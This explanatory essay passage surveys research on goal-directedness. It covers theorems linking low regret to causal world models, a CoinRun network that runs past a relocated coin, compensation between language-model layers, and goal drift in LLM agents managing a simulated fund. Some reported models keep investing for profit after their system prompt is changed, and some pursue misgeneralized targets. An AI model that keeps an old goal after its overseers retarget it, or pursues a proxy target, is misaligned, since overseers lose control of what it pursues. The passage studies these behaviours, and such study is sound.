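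The two approaches agree more closely if the observer records behavior under many conditions. Describing the mouse as a device requires listing what it does for each kind of ice and each location of the cheese, so the description grows with every new condition, while "it wants the cheese" predicts every choice. The causal experiments vary these conditions, so they produce the observations that make it useful to assume a goal.

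### What low regret requires

A very simple system could pass the test on the ice with only two fixed policies and a switch that changes policy after a run of misses. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem about regret which implies that a system must contain more than this to pass a much stricter test. Regret is the average utility of the best policy minus that of the policy the system follows. For a mouse that keeps going right on the reversed ice, it is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

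By the theorem, if a system keeps its regret below a bound δ under a large set of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the system's policies alone. The model covers everything that influences the utility, including which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. It is exact when the regret is zero. For small regret, the errors grow in proportion to δ, and the observer may miss weak causal links.

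The theorem's conditions are demanding. The changes must include fixing or shifting the value of every variable in the environment, and random mixtures of these. The system knows which change has occurred but gets no practice afterwards. The best policy must depend on how the environment behaves, and the system's decision must not affect its utility by changing the environment. Even then, there are rare exceptions in which the probabilities happen to have very special values.

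The last of the four conditions rules out the mouse on ice, because the mouse's choice affects the outcome through its position. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to such cases, since they use the condition mainly to simplify the proof. Telling the system what has changed does not weaken the result, because an unannounced change is at least as hard to handle as an announced one and so requires at least as much knowledge.

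A mouse that chooses between two covered bowls meets the condition, since choosing a bowl doesn't move the cheese, and it shows how the proof works. The cheese starts under the right bowl with probability q. Someone lets the mouse know that they will put the cheese under the left bowl with probability m, and otherwise leave it alone. The cheese is then on the right with probability (1 − m)q, so the best choice switches from right to left when

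(1 − m)q = 1/2

With q = 0.9, this happens at m = 4/9. An observer who doesn't know q but sees the mouse switch at 4/9 can work out that q is 0.9. If the mouse's regret may be as high as 0.1, the observer can conclude from the same switch only that q is between 0.81 and 0.99.

With more variables, the switching points also reveal what causes what. Cheese and the smell of cheese usually occur together. If someone moves the cheese, the mouse should follow the smell, but if someone sprays a cheese scent on the empty bowl, the mouse should ignore the smell. A mouse that responds correctly to both changes has treated the cheese as the cause of the smell. The correlation alone can't show this, because the two would also occur together if the smell produced the cheese.

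Richens and Everitt compare their result with a theorem that Ashby and Roger Conant published in 1970, often summarized as "every good regulator must be a model of its system". The theorem shows only that at least one of the best regulators responds to each state of the system in a definite way. A regulator that did the same thing in every state could meet that condition. The internal model principle is closer to their result, since in both, internal structure is inferred from success in a strict test.

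Under the causal definition, a single appropriate response to a changed mechanism can reveal a decision, whereas this theorem requires low regret under changes to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that a system robust to fewer changes would still have to learn part of the causal model. So a mouse that copes with reversed ice has shown that it registers which way the ice carries it, but it may not have shown that it knows what cheese smells like.

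### Many goals in one world

A second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns systems that can pursue many different goals. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem applies to a system if, for every goal up to depth n, the system's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

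Let P be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to another state. The theorem says that an observer can estimate P from the system's policy with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.75 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 for goals of depth 11 and at most 0.06 for goals of depth 101. The proof assumes a finite environment whose probabilities stay the same and in which the system can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the system sees the full state and never chooses at random.

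The proof again relies on a switching point. Suppose that the mouse can return to the middle after every attempt to go right. An observer gives it a goal with two ways to achieve it: landing on the right at most r times in 20 attempts, or landing there more than r times. Each option begins with a different action, which shows the observer which one the mouse is aiming for. With p = 0.75, the mouse lands on the right more than 14 times with probability 0.62, and more than 15 times with probability 0.41. The best mouse therefore changes its first action between r = 14 and r = 15, and the observer can infer that p is about 0.75.

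A system doesn't need such knowledge for goals it must achieve with its next step. Richens and colleagues prove that one can infer nothing definite about the probabilities from the policy of a system that is optimal only for these goals. Such a system has to know which action is best, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

They also trained agents in a random simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's conditions. The observer's method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and this error fell as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

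*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can see only in part. For random choices in a fully visible environment, δ must be less than one half, because a mouse that tossed a coin to decide between "at most r" and "more than r" would succeed half the time without knowing anything about the ice. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds for less versatile agents, which need only handle goals offering a choice between two sequences.

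These results concern new goals in an unchanged world, which is nearly the reverse of an invariance test. Richens and colleagues argue that pursuing the same goal in a changed world requires more knowledge. To plan in a familiar environment, a system needs to know what tends to follow each action. If two features of that environment always change together, the system doesn't need to know which causes the other until someone interferes with one of them.

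Neither theorem shows that a system uses a model to choose its actions. Richens and colleagues state that theirs proves only that the policy encodes one. For example, an engineer who knew everything about the ice could write an enormous table listing the best action for every goal and every history. An observer could extract p from the table by the method above, even though the table contains no predictions of where the mouse will land. To find out whether a system uses a model, we need a test like the proposed swap of self-models in Bongard's robot.

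## Trained neural networks in changed environments

The researchers wrote down the aim of Bongard's robot, but nobody writes a target into a trained neural network. The network's behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network scores well at some task. The developers choose the task and the scoring but may not know which outcome the finished network pursues. An invariance test can help them find out, because targets that coincide in training may no longer coincide once the environment changes.

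### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, has to get past monsters and other obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. After training on 100,000 computer-generated levels, the network reached the coin competently. The team then put the coin at a random reachable spot. The network still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

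Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that their network touched the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels with a randomly placed coin. A program that only ran and jumped to the right touched it in 55.50 percent, because the coin often lies on the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the network did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, the network kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it, like James's iron filings pressing against the card.

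### Whether the network lost its target

One could say that the network's target was the coin, and that it lost this target when the coin moved. Alternatively, its target may always have been the end of the level, in which case it passed the invariance test for that target, and the developers had misidentified it.

The weights stayed the same between training and the test, so training had settled what the network would do about a coin halfway along. But this doesn't prove that the coin was never the target. Sperry's frogs missed the lure after he rotated their eyes, though they were surely trying to catch it. Similarly, an unfamiliar picture might have kept the network from reaching a coin it was pursuing.

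Two pieces of evidence count against this excuse. First, Langosco and colleagues compared the network's critic's estimates of future reward for pictures with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no significant difference at any stage. Second, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) points out that a network that had been going to the end to get the coin no longer needs to if the coin is directly in front of the player. The standard network goes there anyway, so it did not intend to get the coin. A network trained with coins in many places stops heading for the end, so it meets this test of intention.

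"The end of the level" is still ambiguous, since it could mean the wall or simply as far right as possible. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the player pass through the wall. A network whose target was the wall should have stayed there or come back, but all 114 times this one reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic typically gave its highest estimate just before the wall. The actor's behavior therefore fits the target of going as far right as possible, while the critic's estimates fit the wall, and neither target is the coin.

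Even "moving right" may not be a target. A rule such as "press right, and jump when something is in the way" would produce much the same behavior. Langosco and colleagues call their result goal misgeneralization, which they define to exclude mere rules. The system must earn little reward in the new environment, and its behavior must be easier to predict as an agent's than as a device's, by the method of Orseau, McGill and Legg. Langosco and colleagues checked this definition on artificially generated paths in a small grid. Paths to the goal's old position scored 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, where a lower score means better prediction. Paths that wandered at random unless they met a memorized route scored 72 as an agent and 69 as a device. But they did not calculate these scores for CoinRun, and they note that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments. A more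 direct test would be a level in which the only way forward starts with a detour to the left, because a rule for pressing right would get stuck there.

In another of their experiments, the training left the intended target ambiguous. A network learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and the team then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, so color affected where it went more than shape did. But to call that choice a mistake, an investigator would first have to decide whether the developers had meant "yellow things" or "lines".

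### More varied training

Fairly little variety in training is enough to produce a network that does pursue the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level then collected coins anywhere. That network kept its target under larger changes than any in its training.

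Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why rare exceptions in training may not be enough to teach a network the intended goal. Suppose a simulated mouse can earn at most 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 98 percent of the training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.02 on average. If training stops once the average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce either a mouse that goes to the corner or one that goes to the cheese.

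One remedy uses regret, the gap between the mouse's result and the best possible one. A second program finds the levels where the mouse's regret is highest and trains it on those. A mouse that heads for the corner and ignores the cheese has high regret in exactly the levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it trains on these levels often. With ordinary training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless at least about 10 percent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere, whereas 1 percent was enough to prevent this with all the regret-based methods. In another maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1 percent was enough even with ordinary training. The regret-based methods could still fail when levels with the cheese away from its usual place were so rare that the second program seldom found any.

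Armstrong and colleagues instead used unrewarded pictures from the new levels. Their program identified two possible targets that 100,000 training levels had not distinguished, the coin and the right-hand end, and a person could then choose between them with a single answer. After further training on the chosen target, the network touched the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, and it turned back for a coin that the standard network had left behind.

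### Layers that make up for one another

Researchers can also change a network's internals without changing its environment. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text by passing the text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the final sum determines a score for each possible next token. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens, while the other layers, called MLPs, work on one position at a time.

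McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested a 7-billion-weight model on 1,209 unfinished factual statements, including one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They disabled one layer at a time by replacing its output with the output it had produced for a different statement. When they disabled an attention layer, a later attention layer often added more to the score of the model's top-ranked word. Some late MLPs, which normally lower that score, lowered it less. Around the middle of the stack, these two responses offset about 70 percent of the drop in the score.

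When one layer of a language model is disabled, later layers may make up for part of the loss. This is compensation rather than repair, since the disabled layer stays disabled, but it may not serve any goal. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose one part of the model adds 1 to a word's score, and a later part always subtracts 70 percent of whatever the first part adds, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. If someone disables the first part, the later part has nothing to subtract, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1. An investigator would record 70 percent compensation, although nothing in the model acted to restore the score.

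Rushing and Nanda found another cause of the compensation that is even less like pursuing a goal. Before computing the final scores, the model divides its running sum by the sum's size. Disabling a part usually makes the sum smaller, so the remaining parts are divided by a smaller number and have more effect on the scores. They estimate that this accounts for up to about 30 percent of the compensation on average. They also found that the compensation varied greatly from word to word, and that the model sometimes predicted the next word better without the disabled part.

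A third explanation comes closer to compensation for a goal. Under what Rushing and Nanda call the iterative inference hypothesis, the running sum is a rough guess at the next word, and each layer adjusts it to make it more accurate. If one part fails, the signal that its work is needed remains, and a later part can respond to it. In a task that requires copying the right name from earlier in a sentence, some "backup" parts begin copying names when they receive the input that normally goes to the main ones. But Rushing and Nanda note that nothing seems to compensate for some other parts, including those that look up the previous word.

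More recent work suggests that layers correct one another even in intact networks. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. This pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on. When they doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer in some cases supplied part of it. They suggest that one layer adds several possible meanings and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this idea. If they are right, much of the apparent self-repair could be a by-product of this filtering.

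The causal definition of an agent suggests also checking whether a response continues when it can no longer have any effect. Within a single prediction, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones, so a later layer would respond to a disabled earlier layer exactly as before even if someone disconnected the later layer's output. The later layer is therefore not responding for the sake of the final score. Training may nevertheless have favored the response because it improved scores. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training occasionally breaks parts of a network by accident, which would make it useful for other parts to take over. This would explain why a model can cope with damage that does not occur in ordinary use.

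### Returning to the topic

A language model can also compensate over a whole answer, which gives a clearer target to test. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain things such as how to calculate probability. At every word of a model's answer, they added a fixed pattern to its activations, the intermediate results that pass between its layers. Each pattern pushed the model towards an unrelated topic. In the terms used for the rubber bowl, they clamped the disturbance instead of releasing it.

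In one answer, the model Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation. Another model, acting as judge, gave the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

Such recoveries are real but rare. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8 percent it restarted and improved. Four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. None of the 7,892 unsteered answers contained a restart, so the steering must have caused the restarts. These figures include only restarts that the model put into words, so they exclude any silent return to the topic.

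McKenzie and colleagues then tested what the model was responding to by giving an unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer. It corrected itself in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, so irrelevant text alone can trigger a restart, without the model detecting interference with its activations. But the text didn't fully explain why the model then stayed on topic while the steering continued. The model's own text after a restart helped it about twice as much as relevant text of the same length supplied by the team. When the team switched off 26 internal patterns associated with self-correction, successful recoveries fell from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. Switching off random patterns caused no such reduction.

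People who drift off topic while speaking may also notice it only from their own words, so the model's reliance on the text does not count against it. Its low success rate matters more. With the target "a relevant answer", Llama-3.3-70B visibly corrected its course in about 4 percent of answers. An instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic raised this to 14.8 percent. In another experiment, a smaller model trained on examples of self-correction restarted more often, but its restarts were no more successful, so it had learned to show the sign of compensation without getting better at compensating.

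### Goal drift

Developers increasingly use language models as agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how well such agents kept a goal while managing a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, told the agent either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. No investment served both goals. News articles and emails from people connected with the fund then encouraged the agent to pursue the other goal, but never ordered it to switch.

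The main drift score compares each agent with a copy that received no such messages. If the copy put 80 percent of its available money into investments that served its goal, and the pressured agent put in 60 percent, the drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a plain instruction to maximize profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when given one to minimize emissions. Telling them that the assigned goal was their "one and only goal" reduced the drift significantly. With that wording, the best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

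Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and a clearer system prompt. Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini had zero drift over 30 simulated quarters, apart from minor fluctuations. In a harder test, they let GPT-4o-mini run the fund until it had drifted, then gave another model GPT-4o-mini's full record and control of the fund for ten more quarters. In a third test, they replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 quarters.

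| Model | Under pressure | After taking over from a drifting agent | After the system prompt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Keeps the goal | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Keeps the goal | Returns to the goal | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | Keeps the goal | Identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Adopts the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | Keeps the goal | Identifies the goal but pursues it poorly | Adopts the new goal |
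| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Keeps the goal | Drifts | Adopts the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Keeps the goal | Drifts to some extent | Keeps the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Keeps the goal | Drifts | Keeps the old goal |

How the models in the table compare depends heavily on the choice of test. All seven look equally firm under pressure alone, and only the other two tests distinguish them. Developers have since released more capable models than any of these.

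Some of the measured drift may also reflect doubt about what the target is. An employee told to "maximize profits" who then received a series of emails from investors worried about the climate might reasonably conclude that the fund's aims had changed. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini struggled in the takeover test until the system prompt explicitly required the agent to use its whole budget, including the money in shares it already held. After that, it returned to the goal consistently. As in CoinRun, an agent that appears to have lost its target may have been given a badly specified one.

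Failure can also reflect a lack of ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines goal-directedness by how fully a model uses the abilities it has. Suppose a model measures objects accurately when that is its only task, but guesses their sizes when measuring is one step in a longer task. Its poor result on the longer task counts against its goal-directedness, whereas the same result from a model that could not measure at all would not. The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks and found that most were not fully goal-directed.

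Changing the environment helps to separate ability from goal-directedness. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent coped well with altered environments as long as the task stayed equally difficult. It did worse when the task became harder, which may reflect its ability more than its target. But irrelevant features that resembled a goal also affected its behavior. This casts more doubt on whether the agent has a fixed target, because such features don't make the real goal harder to reach.

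### Adapting with fixed weights

The causal definition of an agent generally excludes a program whose developers have frozen its policy. This exclusion fits the CoinRun network, which chooses every move from the current picture alone and keeps no record of what its earlier moves did. If someone swapped the left and right buttons, the network could not learn from the results that anything had changed.

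A language model's weights are also fixed, but the text it responds to includes the results of its earlier actions. Menon and colleagues told agents to minimize emissions, then switch to pursuing profits once a fund had passed a certain threshold. Most of the newer models recognized when the fund had passed it, without any change to their weights, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B then had trouble acting on the new goal. Whether the system keeps a record of events and can use it therefore matters more than whether its weights are frozen.

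The record can also lead a model away from its goal, since the model can learn a mistake from it as easily as a fact about the environment. The Qwen model resisted 30 quarters of pressure but drifted when it took over another agent's transcript, although its weights were the same in both tests. Arike and colleagues found signs that older models increasingly copied patterns in the text as it grew longer.

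### A target that one sentence can replace

A language model is very easy to retarget through its prompt. GPT-5.1 kept investing for profit through 30 quarters of hostile emails, but a short edit to its system prompt made it immediately invest for low emissions instead. This is what one would expect if the prompt, unlike the emails, specifies the target the model pursues.

By the same reasoning, Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed when they kept to the old goal after the edit. Their earlier purchases may have served as a second set of instructions. When Menon and colleagues changed the prompt, the record already contained 15 quarters of investing for profit, and a model that continues the pattern in its record will keep investing for profit.

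It is also unclear which messages should count as part of the blueprint. In another test, Menon and colleagues left the profit goal in the system prompt and added a user's message asking for low emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini models and the non-thinking Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the user. An investigator who treats the user's message as a disturbance will conclude that these models lost their target, while one who thinks users are entitled to set the goal will conclude that they rightly adopted a new one. The models' behavior can't settle which reading is correct, so the investigator has to decide before the test who is entitled to change the target.
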